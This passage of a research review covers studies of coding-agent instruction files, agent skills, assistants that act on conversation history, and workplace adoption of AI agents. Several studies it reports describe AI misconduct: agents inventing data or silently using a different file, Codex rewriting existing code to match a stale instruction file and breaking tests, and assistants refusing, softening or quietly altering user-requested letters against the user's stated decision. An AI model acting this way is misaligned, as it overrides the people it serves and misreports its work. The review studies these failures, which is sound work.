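| 20 | 149 | 152 |
| 50 | 373 | 261 |
| 100 | 745 | 317 |
| 200 | 1,490 | 333 |

The formula leaves out rewrites, which account for most deleted instructions. It therefore describes growth between rewrites, and few real files will come near 745 instructions.

Chakrabarti attributes the falling rate to people forgetting why they added a rule. When a developer adds a rule, she knows which mistake prompted it, but a few commits later perhaps nobody does. Deleting the rule could bring the mistake back, while keeping it takes up only a little space and attention.

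Testing the rules is hard because they can overlap. Suppose two rules each stop an agent from publishing untested code. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both lets the mistake return. To be certain which rules matter in a file of 39 instructions, a developer would have to test about 550 billion combinations. A much smaller check would be enough, but even that takes longer than leaving a rule alone.

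### Other explanations for the pattern

Chakrabarti tested four other explanations against the deletion records.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go out of date | Older rules face a higher chance of deletion | The chance falls with age |
| The project moves on to other concerns | Older rules face a higher chance of deletion | The chance falls, and authors delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people do |
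| Weak rules go early, leaving sturdier ones | The chance falls along a particular curve | That curve fits worse than a constant chance |
| People have a fixed amount of time for pruning | The number of deletions stays flat as a file grows | Deletions increase with file size, though less than in proportion |

The last explanation may account for part of the pattern. But when Chakrabarti compared instructions in files of the same size, older instructions were still less likely to be deleted.

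The finding about authors fits the explanation that people forget why rules exist, because the person who wrote a rule is the most likely to remember its purpose. But that person may also feel freer than a colleague to remove it.

People may also be tidying up what they have just written. In Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' sample, commits that deleted single lines came a median of 16.6 hours after the previous change to the file, compared with 36.7 hours for all commits. A developer who corrects a rule from the day before may remember the older rules but not be looking at them, and commit records cannot distinguish this from forgetting.

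### An experiment with recorded reasons

To test the explanation directly, Chakrabarti set up small artificial tasks in which one model maintained a list of instructions for another. The tasks came from IFEval, a set of writing requests with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly three sentences. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and gave the model maintaining the list only a vague description of each task.

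In each round, the second model wrote a response using the current list. The program checked two of the hidden requirements and reported any failure in general terms, for example that the punctuation broke a rule. The maintainer could then add or delete instructions. Each round used a fresh copy of the maintainer, which had access only to the list and the latest results.

In one version, the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction that recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, and what would prove the guess wrong. Later maintainers saw the comments, but the model that wrote the responses did not.

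After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, lists without comments were on average 211.3% longer than the original instructions, while lists with comments were only 1.4% longer. The originals averaged 2.2 instructions per task, so lists without comments had about seven instructions and lists with comments had about two. With either kind of list, responses met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% with the original instructions.

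Shorter runs tested which part of the comments mattered. About half of the benefit disappeared when maintainers wrote comments that nobody read back, and almost all of it disappeared when they wrote free-form notes instead of filling in set fields. Comments borrowed from unrelated tasks shortened the lists as much as real ones, but the responses then met fewer requirements, so a short list alone does not show that the maintainer understood what it was deleting.

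More capable maintainers let the lists grow longer. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the originals, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 ended with 6.7 times as many. Comments also helped Opus more. This suggests that having a better agent maintain a file won't by itself keep it short. The same model followed the instructions in both cases, so the result does not show how many instructions a stronger reader would need.

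In a small test on 11 real instruction files, another model worked out the likely reason for each instruction from the project's history. A maintainer then pruned the files, removing 17.1% of the instructions when it had those reasons and 6.0% when it didn't.

The main experiment shows that losing the reasons can cause this kind of growth and that recording them can prevent it. It cannot show how much of the growth in real projects has this cause, because its maintainers were made to forget everything after each round, whereas human developers forget gradually and can ask one another.

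Real files rarely record reasons in the way the experiment did. Chakrabarti found phrases such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9% of instructions. This is probably an undercount, since reasons can take other forms. Zarzycki, using models, found a reason for about a quarter of directives. Files that had ever contained a phrase like "because" went through a third fewer rewrites. The reasons may have helped, or careful teams may both explain their rules and keep their files in order.

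### Entrenched rules and unrecorded habits

A rule that people keep because checking it would take more effort than leaving it in place is entrenched on a small scale. The same could happen to the events team if everyone forgot the purpose of a column added to its tracker.

The file as a whole is much less entrenched than the rules in it. Developers can replace it in an afternoon, and the rewrites show that many do. Among additions that repeated an instruction the file had once held, Chakrabarti found that 60% restored something a rewrite had removed. The rewrites had apparently removed some useful rules along with the useless ones.

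Organisations had similar trouble with written rules long before agents existed. Chakrabarti cites a 1998 study by Martin Schulz, which found that organisations created new rules more slowly as existing ones accumulated. Instruction files showed no such slowdown after a rewrite, but most of them are less than two years old.

Developers can reduce the problem with little effort by writing down why they add each rule, for example in the CLAUDE.md comments that Claude Code hides from the model. Someone still has to keep the comments accurate, which programmers have often failed to do with comments in code.

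None of these studies measured the second link, whether people changed how they work. Repository records could help researchers measure it by letting them compare the commit messages people wrote before and after their projects introduced a rule about commit messages for agents. If people's messages moved towards the agents' format more than in similar projects without the rule, that would be evidence that people had adapted. The researchers would have to leave out projects where software rejects messages in any other format.

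Dependence on an agent is harder to find in a repository, because the number of rules written for the agent doesn't show whether people can work without it. A project with hundreds of rules could have members who can still build and test everything by hand, and one with a ten-line file could have nobody left who understands the code. The files might even make it easier to work without an agent, since 86.2% of instruction sets contain some knowledge about the project, which a person can read too.

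## Controlled experiments on files, formats and stored history

Repository records can show that a project has an instruction file, but not how well its agent would have done without one. To find out, researchers can delete the file and give the agent the same task again, as several groups did in 2026. Other groups compared how agents and people do office work, or tested what people do when an assistant changes something they asked for.

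### Do instruction files help the agent?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex with two models, and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real bug reports from popular Python projects, and 138 newer tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed all the tests.

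Each agent tried every task once without an instruction file and once with a file it had drafted using its own set-up command. On the newer tasks, it also tried them with the file the project's developers had written.

| File | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Agent-written, newer tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| Developer-written, newer tasks | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

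Chance could easily explain each of these changes in success. The developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own, but not significantly better than no file.

The files did change how the agents worked. Agents ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. They used uv, a program for managing Python components, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the overviews that many files give of a project's structure did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

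*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. The researchers had Codex recreate 124 small changes that developers had already made in ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3, and the median amount of text the model produced fell 16.6%. The researchers checked in 50 of the results that the agent had made a serious attempt, but did not test whether the code worked.

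A third experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), measured both success and speed, but on far fewer tasks. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, from three projects. The agents worked without a context file, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, giving 288 scored runs.

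| Condition | Claude Code's success rate | Codex's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. But in Khatri's simulations, an experiment of this size would miss a true 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

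### Why the results differ

The choice of agent can't be the main reason the earlier studies disagreed. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2 as well as Claude models, and Lulla and colleagues used a coding version of GPT-5.2. With developers' files, GPT-5.2 did about 20% more reasoning in Gloaguen's study, while the coding version produced less output in Lulla's. Khatri suggests that the studies disagreed partly because they tested different companies' agents, but mistakenly describes Gloaguen and colleagues as having tested only Claude models.

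The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. Lulla and colleagues used tasks that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files. They also chose projects whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its conventions. The newer tasks in the other study averaged 119 changed lines, and one changed almost 2,000. A short description of a project might save a larger share of the time on a small task.

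The two groups also measured different things. An instruction file adds text that the model must process at every step, which raises the cost of a run even if the agent finishes sooner. In Lulla and colleagues' data, the agent worked faster, but the median total of text processed and produced rose by 1.3%. They didn't test the code, so some of the time saved could have come from less checking. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

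One project in Khatri's experiment shows how a file can save time without improving success. Its AGENTS.md included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, and it is based on just five tasks, so it needs repeating. But the warning is a plausible explanation, because an agent can't tell how slow the tests are without running them.

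### What a null result means for the people who write the files

A null result is one in which any effect is too small to distinguish from chance. It doesn't prove that a file is useless.

Averages can hide a file's effect because many tasks are too easy or too hard for the file to matter. In pilot runs for *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code always solved 47% of tasks and never solved 27%, whatever rules it had, so the rules could affect only the remaining 26%. If a file raised success on those tasks by ten points, the overall rate would rise by only 2.6 points, about the gain that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for developers' files.

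Even a 2.4-point gain could be worth having. In the experiment, developer-written files raised GPT-5.2's average cost from 38 to 54 cents per task. If the gain is real, 100 tasks would cost an extra $16 and produce two or three more successes. If each success saved a developer half an hour, the time saved over those 100 tasks would roughly make up for an hour spent writing the file.

The results are stronger evidence that ordinary instruction files don't greatly increase success. They give a team little reason to write a long overview of code that the agent can read for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out agent-written files for now, and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the README doesn't already cover.

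In these experiments, an agent succeeds if its code passes tests, which seldom check whether the code follows a team's conventions. A file that has no effect on the scores may therefore still help a team that wants its code written in a particular way. The files tested were also short, averaging 641 words on the newer tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a reorganisation as thorough as that of OpenAI's Codex team is worth the effort.

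### Whether the contents matter

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the content of the rules matters. They chose 58 tasks that Claude Code sometimes solved and gave it different sets of rules. It succeeded on 50.0% of tasks without rules and on 63.8% with either expert-chosen rules or rule files picked at random from GitHub. Rules meant for a different kind of programming worked about as well as rules that matched the task.

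The researchers suggest that having any rules at all makes the model more careful. All seven kinds of rule file beat the runs without rules, which they take as modest evidence that rules help. But they compared all seven with the same 58 runs without rules. In their second experiment, Claude Code succeeded on 60.3% of the same tasks without rules. Against that figure, the best sets of rules gained only 3.5 points, so the first runs without rules may just have gone badly.

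In one condition, the researchers shuffled the sentences of a popular set of rules into a random order, which came close to testing form separately from content. The success rate went from 60.3% to 56.9%, a difference well within chance. If this result holds up in larger experiments, people could spend less time arranging such files neatly.

By contrast, success on 35 tasks fell by 20 points when the researchers removed a single rule against changing unrelated code. This was the largest effect among the 18 rules, and the researchers acknowledge that it would not survive a strict correction for testing so many. The rule is still sensible because it limits how much of a project an agent can reshape on its own initiative.

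*Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) also found that rules had little effect on success. Agents passed about 50% of tasks whether they had no rules, public rules or automatically refined rules. The refined rules mainly shortened the code, from an average of 8.5 lines to 5.7 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite.

### When written expertise helps

Written procedures have helped much more where the agent lacked specialist knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are folders of instructions that agents open when needed, on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and office work. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills prepared by people with relevant expertise raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

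The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 12.6 in office work and 11.6 in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more about programming than about specialised scientific procedures. That existing knowledge may also help explain why instruction files for programming projects add so little.

Their average probably overstates the benefit on everyday work, because the researchers rejected tasks from the benchmark if skills made no measurable difference to them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made 84 of the same tasks more realistic by requiring agents to choose skills for themselves. Agents often failed to open useful skills even when they were directly available, and did worse when they had to search a collection of 34,000. Without the specially prepared skills, they did little better than with no skills.

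Agents did worse when they wrote their own skills. In three set-ups, Li and colleagues had the agent write a set of skills and then attempt the task using only those. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written. Others used effort on writing skills when they needed it for the task, or followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

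Agents' own files also did worst in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. This is evidence that the artifacts an agent makes don't always help it. But in both cases the researchers had told the agents to write the files, so the results don't show that agents would choose to write unhelpful ones.

Together, the experiments give some support to the distinction between tidying information and supplying what is missing. In SkillsBench, written expertise raised the score of GPT-5.5 in Codex by 19.7 points, but that of the weakest set-up, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, by only 4.1. This suggests that better models still benefit from written expertise. However, none of the experiments directly compared the same facts in loose prose and in a neat format for office work.

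### Do agents pull work into forms that suit them?

Wang and colleagues ran the closest test of how agents approach ordinary office tasks, comparing 48 freelancers' sessions with those of four agent set-ups. Three freelancers did each of the 16 tasks, using whatever software they liked. The researchers recorded their keystrokes, mouse movements and screens, and collected the same kinds of record from the agents. A program then divided every recording into steps with a stated purpose, such as formatting a spreadsheet, so that the researchers could match the freelancers' steps with the agents'.

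The agents wrote programs for nearly every task. They took 88.3% to 96.6% less time than the freelancers and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less.

But the agents' work was worse. They sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. When an agent couldn't read a file the user had supplied, it might find and use a different one. A user who saw only the finished document could easily miss either problem.

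Writing code probably explains part of the agents' speed, but the researchers didn't run the same agents without code. Agents also type faster than people and don't take breaks. The researchers selected skills that seemed feasible to automate, which may have favoured programming. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the gap in quality is weak evidence about today's best agents.

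The result also concerns how agents do their own work, which is different from reshaping anyone else's. An agent can build a budget with code and hand over an ordinary spreadsheet that its user edits as before. The user would have to adapt only if later changes required the code, or if the spreadsheet's layout suited the program better than the person. The experiment ended when the agents delivered their results, so it couldn't show whether users had to adapt.

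### When an agent changes existing work to match a file

In another experiment, an agent did reshape work that people might have relied on. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file disagreed with the code. For example, the file might require one way of displaying status messages while all the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each had to add a feature.

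The agents followed the file in 90.1% of the relevant choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent's software presents the two sources. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that, for instance, a command hidden on a web page cannot take control of the agent. The same training can lead the model to rely on an outdated instruction file rather than the code itself.

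To test a remedy, the researchers added a sentence to the user's own settings telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and Codex stopped rewriting the code. This shows that the problem is easy to correct, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because such an explicit instruction would probably change the agents' behaviour under most explanations.

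The remedy could also fail in a project deliberately changing its conventions, where a team might update the file first and expect agents to write new code in the new way. The agents in the experiment had no information about which source was older, so preferring the file was a reasonable guess, although the researchers had designed the test so that this guess was wrong.

Outdated files do occur in real projects. After the developers of Supabase, a database service, moved its dashboard from version 18 of the React toolkit to version 19, a skill file still listed the old version for 13 days. An agent that followed the file would have avoided methods that the new version allowed. Similarly, an agent working on the events team's tracker could change new entries to match a category that the team had stopped using.

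Structured records can also help people correct an agent. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a record of an agent's finished work into an editable diagram of the steps it took. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed work that contained mistakes, some caused by the agent and others by the original request. They understood the work better and found more errors with the diagram than with the prompt-based view alone.

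When participants had a related task to do next, editing the diagram and editing the earlier prompt worked about equally well. People made the format useful by comparing it with other evidence, such as the files and the final result. The study is small, but it supports making formats that people can inspect rather than keeping a record only for the agent.

### When the assistant remembers an earlier decision

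A stored history helps an assistant work out what a user wants, but it can mislead the assistant when the user changes her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* reports three studies of assistants that acted on their picture of a user instead of her latest instruction.

In the first study, Yang collected 118 public reports from users of assistants, companion chatbots and role-playing programs. One user had asked for several pictures in a day and had said more than once that the next would be the last. The assistant cited these statements, called the requests procrastination and refused to help with another. The reports show what can happen but not how often, because people tend to post about unusual experiences.

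The second study tested six models in a simulated conversation with an executive who had removed an employee called Alex. Over ten rounds, the executive either defended the decision, wavered about it, or came to see it as a mistake. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation so far, either offering Alex the job back or announcing a search for someone else.

The models produced the requested message in 197 of 270 runs, ranging from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any previous conversation, they complied all 130 times. This is good evidence that the resistance was caused by the conversation rather than by a general reluctance to write such messages.

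Of the messages the models did produce, 36% contained changes that the executive hadn't requested. Most of these changes softened the decision but left it intact, for example by adding an apology. Models went further in a second scenario, in which a founder spent ten rounds preparing to take a company public and then decided to keep it private. The founder asked for an email telling the board about the decision. In 36 of 90 runs, the email instead described a pause or delay. Models refused to write the email or withheld it in another 45 runs, and wrote what the founder had asked for in only nine.

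Some resistance may be useful, because a person who reverses an important decision without explanation might welcome a question before the email goes out. The executive and founder could answer an open objection, but they might not notice an email that quietly changed the decision. The comparison without the earlier conversation covered only Alex's case, so it doesn't show how much the history contributed to the changes in the founder's email.

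### Completing a task and carrying out a decision

For the third study, Yang recruited 360 people in the United States to find out what users do when this happens. In a fictional scenario, each participant invested $10,000 in a start-up and wrote a letter recommending it to others. After a major investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

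Yang had written all the assistant's responses in advance and assigned them at random. Some participants received the cancellation letter. Others first had to answer an objection or say whether they wanted to hear the assistant's view. A final group received a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, with no notice of the difference.

| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter |
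|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly opposed going ahead | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision without citing earlier reasons | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questioned the decision by citing the user's earlier reasons | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Supplied a suspension letter instead | 86.7% | 11.7% |

In the final group, 45 of 60 people (75%) sent the suspension letter. That was almost as many as in the group whose assistant complied, but very few people in the final group carried out the decision they had made. A log that recorded only whether a letter was sent would have shown the two assistants performing about equally well.

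The same distinction applies to everyday office work. Suppose the events team asks its agent to cancel a bar booking, and the agent instead emails the bar to hold the booking for another month. That would be influence but not dependence, since the team's members might still be able to write the email themselves.

Participants who received the wrong letter rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than those who received the right one. Open objections were much easier to notice, but many people in those groups sent no letter at all. Asking permission to give advice avoided secretly changing the decision, but it reduced the number of letters sent about as much as open objections did.

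It is harder to say how many people the substituted letter persuaded. Of the 45 who sent it, 34 later said they wanted a suspension and 11 still wanted to cancel. But 43.3% of the group whose assistant had complied also ended up favouring suspension, even though nearly all of that group had sent cancellation letters, so some people would have changed their minds anyway. Others may have read the letter and accepted it, or adjusted their stated wishes to match what they had sent.

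Participants could ask for changes but couldn't edit the letter directly. Those who asked for a cancellation got a corrected letter, while those who asked only for a different tone got one that still contained the suspension. In a real email program, more people might have fixed the letter themselves. The money and recipients were fictional, which gave people less reason to read carefully.

Yang excluded 125 of the 485 people who finished the experiment because an incident on the recruitment platform had coincided with unusually short completion times. Including them made little difference. The share of the substitution group that sent a cancellation letter fell from 11.7% to 11.2%.

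Of the people who received an altered letter, 75.0% sent it. The researcher arranged for everyone in that group to receive one, so the figure doesn't estimate how often assistants alter letters. The experiment also doesn't show that history made the letter more persuasive. Citing a person's own earlier reasons had no detectable effect beyond that of a general challenge, and people might have missed an unmarked change just as easily if the assistant had made it by mistake.

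All of this history came from one conversation, real or scripted, not from notes kept across sessions. Persistent memory could make the problem worse by preserving old decisions for longer, or it could help by recording when the user had changed her mind.

### Learning with and without AI

Yang's experiment tests influence over a decision, but people can also lose or fail to gain the skills they need to work alone. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior programmers. They knew Python but had to learn an unfamiliar library, or collection of ready-made code, to write two short programs. Only some had an AI chat assistant for this task, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

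The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The assistant group finished slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance. Assistant users who asked for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were keener to learn.

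This is evidence that AI can keep people from gaining a skill, but not that they lost one, because nobody had known the library beforehand. A newcomer to the events team who learned the job from the tracker could likewise fail to gain the skills, while an experienced organiser might keep hers for years. To show dependence, a trial would have to measure people's work before they had the agent and again after taking it away.

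The trial also tested only a chat window that answered questions, in one short learning session, so its quiz scores don't show how an agent that did more of the work would affect people. Such an agent might leave them with less practice, but it could also free time for harder tasks or produce documentation that a motivated learner could study.

### The missing experiment on teams

None of these experiments randomly gave some working teams an agent that could reorganise their records and then compared them over time with similar teams without one. The experiments on instruction files had no human participants. Wang and colleagues observed individuals doing separate tasks, and Yang's participants typically finished in about 16 minutes. In the hypothetical events team, people took months to start writing shorter emails and stop using the notebook, and both changes depended on what colleagues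 did.

Such a trial would be expensive because each team would count as a single case. People who share a tracker affect one another, so recruiting 20 teams of five would provide 20 cases, not 100. Some teams assigned to work without an agent would probably start using one anyway. The researchers would also need to record decisions and other events that never reached the tracker, such as a complaint made by telephone.

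A smaller trial could give every team an agent and randomise only the format. Half the teams might have the agent fill in their existing checklist, while the other half let it choose the columns. If the second group's meetings began to leave out matters that the first group still discussed, the format would be the likely cause. This would test influence without removing the agent. Testing dependence would still require removing it, which sometimes happens anyway through outages and workplace bans.

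## What companies, workers and usage data show

Companies that use agents every day can show some of what the experiments left out, such as months of adjustment, colleagues who share records and managers who want results. In several detailed studies, Anthropic's researchers interviewed customers, examined their own workplace and analysed large samples of conversations with Claude. But Anthropic sells Claude, and Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

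### Reorganisation at 58 companies

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the economists Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted 66 interviews about nearly 300 uses of AI at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to a Czech account of the study, AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), the most valuable uses were those that required the most organisational change, such as new roles, rebuilt approval processes or a department redesigned around a model. Tools that fitted existing routines, such as presentation helpers, tended to bring little benefit. An operations director at a hospitality company said that an individual employee has no authority to change how the work is done.

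Huxiu's Chinese account *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes some companies that merged product management, design, programming and testing into one job. Others built shared stores of business data so that sales and operations staff could query them with AI.

The same interviewees supplied the measures of both value and reorganisation, which weakens the link between the two as evidence. A manager who has rebuilt a department around an agent has reason to call the result valuable. Companies may also reorganise only around uses that already look promising. And an agent that handles a whole company's approvals will matter more, and disrupt more people's work, than one that tidies slides.

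A company can also reorganise without making its work more readable to an agent. Merging four jobs into one changes who does the work, but people may go on writing and talking as before. The shared data stores, which employers created, are a clearer case of the first link, in which an artifact appears.

In one case, a project manager at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning and write a daily report for clients from what he heard. An agent can now do this, which gives him time to discuss more important problems with the clients. This may be ordinary help, but if the agent collects only progress figures, the manager may no longer hear what a foreman might mention on the phone, such as a delivery that looks doubtful.

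Other interviewees said that salespeople completed fewer reports in their customer database and product developers made fewer slide presentations. This fits the argument that people need to reformat their work less when agents are better at reading it.

### Who gained, and who had to check

Interviewees often said whether a use had been worthwhile and who had benefited. The first three figures below come from Huxiu, and the last comes from the news site The Decoder, as cited by AI Founders.

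| Main result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More output, better quality or new products | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| Direct benefit to workers | 7% |
| No business value so far | About 19% |

Only 1% of uses mainly gave workers more time off. In about 5%, people spent the saved time checking the agent's output. There were fewer than 300 uses in total, so that 5% is at most 15 cases and the exact percentage means little.

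Checking came up much more often as an obstacle. The Decoder counted 49 mentions of too much AI output to review, 43 of resistance from employees and 42 of the need for expert review and testing. Sceptical customers came up 13 times and regulation four times. These figures count mentions, so one company could account for several.

Some of the load came from colleagues. Interviewees spoke of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that someone sends to the IT team without much thought. Such a message may take the sender a few seconds, but each recipient needs ten minutes or more to understand it. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-written financial forecast used outdated assumptions.

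AI Founders argues that a better model will lengthen the queue because it will produce more for people to check. That would happen only if people kept checking the same share of the output, and they could reasonably check a smaller share if the model made fewer mistakes.

One company wanted a document-approval tool to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up. The fast reviewers may have become more skilled, or they may have been accepting whatever the tool proposed. If they were accepting its proposals, the tool would be influencing approvals, but a record of completed reviews would show only greater efficiency.

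### Unused tools and home-made ones

Employers can build tools that nobody adapts to. One law firm's central office created automations that the intended users hardly touched, which AI Founders calls "zombie" applications. At another company, staff described an internal chatbot as very basic, and it lacked funds and was hard to update. In cases like these, the process stops at the first step, which counts against the idea that people will reshape their work around whatever a company installs.

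Employees made other tools themselves. A quality-control worker at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration and learned from Claude that it was written in a language called Python. One team made its own tracker for business deals instead of paying $10,000 a year for a commercial product. Another rebuilt an old application that would have cost $250,000 to replace.

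Each of these tools needs someone to maintain it. The operations director of a large law firm dropped a plan to build a recruitment dashboard with AI after comparing the costs. A commercial product cost $30 to $100 a month. If a hiring manager's time cost $50 an hour, two hours of repairs a month would cost $100, the top of that range.

The chemical worker probably needs Claude, or someone who can program, to repair the filtration monitor. But the plant would depend on the program only if the staff could no longer check the filters the way they did before.

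### Work that the manager's agent can read

According to Huxiu, an engineering executive said that employees used to need their boss to understand what they were doing, and now the boss's AI agent needs to understand it too. Some supervisors begin the day with AI-written reports on each employee's workload and error rate, and can ask why someone slowed down during a particular hour.

This is close to Agre's last stage, in which people find new uses for accumulated records. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reports Anthropic's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information. These observations come from particular workplaces and the press, and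 don't show how common the pressure is.

Some workers didn't share how they used AI or how much time it saved them. A legal assistant called Mark wrote better letters with AI than his colleagues did, and two partners asked how he wrote his prompts. He told the interviewers he wanted to keep his workflow private. An executive found that employees weren't reporting the time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs.

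Employees had a practical reason for this. To automate expert work, a company often needs its experts to write the prompts, design the process and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating with such a project to building his own coffin. Only two of the 58 companies had abolished jobs and laid people off because of automation, but two thirds had reduced their hiring.

Like the Tuscans who were slow to comply with the census, these employees had reason to hold back. Their silence can also make an agent's records less complete, since a process document may leave out the best method in the office if the person who uses it didn't want to share it. But workers can resist only so far, as five of the companies had dismissed people who firmly refused to use AI.

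### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's offices are probably an extreme case of a workplace arranged for agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has "thoroughly molded its workflows around AI". Agents there take part in workplace chats and schedule meetings. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that non-technical employees also have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars and send them to-do lists. These lists closely resemble the events team's tracker.

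Interactive agents began working more total hours than employees in March 2026, and by August they worked six times as many. These figures don't measure each group's share of the work, since an agent and a person can produce very different amounts in an hour. Agents in Claude sessions also spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. If the agent hours include this waiting, six of them contain only about 1.2 hours of activity.

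Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. To illustrate this, they estimate how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary by a software engineer, lists the results for several departments.

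| Department | Reading time for one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Reading about 6.4 million words at that speed would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. But people don't need to read all of it, because much of an agent's output is likely to be intermediate work that matters only if the result is wrong, and they can test a program without reading every line. The table shows that engineers can't read all the output, but it doesn't show how much they would need to read.

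Hochstein also criticises the study for not discussing whether the agents' waiting matters to the business. A company can leave a cheap machine idle for most of the day without losing anything. If the extra output isn't worth much, employees may be right to let the agents wait.

### Meta-work, and whom it helps to read

Employees responded to the large volume of output with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building visibility tools and monitoring agent pipelines. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein gives the highest figure, 29%, for the infrastructure group. These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much working time employees spent on meta-work.

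Most visibility tools probably make agents readable to people, but meta-work also includes writing things for agents to read. The examples include work meant for both kinds of reader.

| Activity at Anthropic | What becomes readable | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a pipeline of agents | The agents' progress | Employees |
| Reviewing agents' performance | The quality of the agents' work | Employees |
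| An agent that sorts other agents' requests | The most pressing requests | Employees, after the agent has chosen |
| Specifications for runs with several agents | What employees want | Agents |
| Operating guides for agents | The company's procedures | Agents |

The number of operating guides grew from a few hundred to 8,500, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter summary of the study. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the staff at more than 3,500, so there are about two guides per employee. As with instruction files, the count shows only that the guides exist.

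The agent that sorts requests belongs partly to both groups. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial and serious help with equal urgency, comparing them to children who treat an unopened juice box like a bleeding finger. A sorting agent would help, but it would also decide what the engineer sees first. If it ranked a serious warning too low, the engineer might be as unlikely to notice it as the events team was to notice the volunteer's message.

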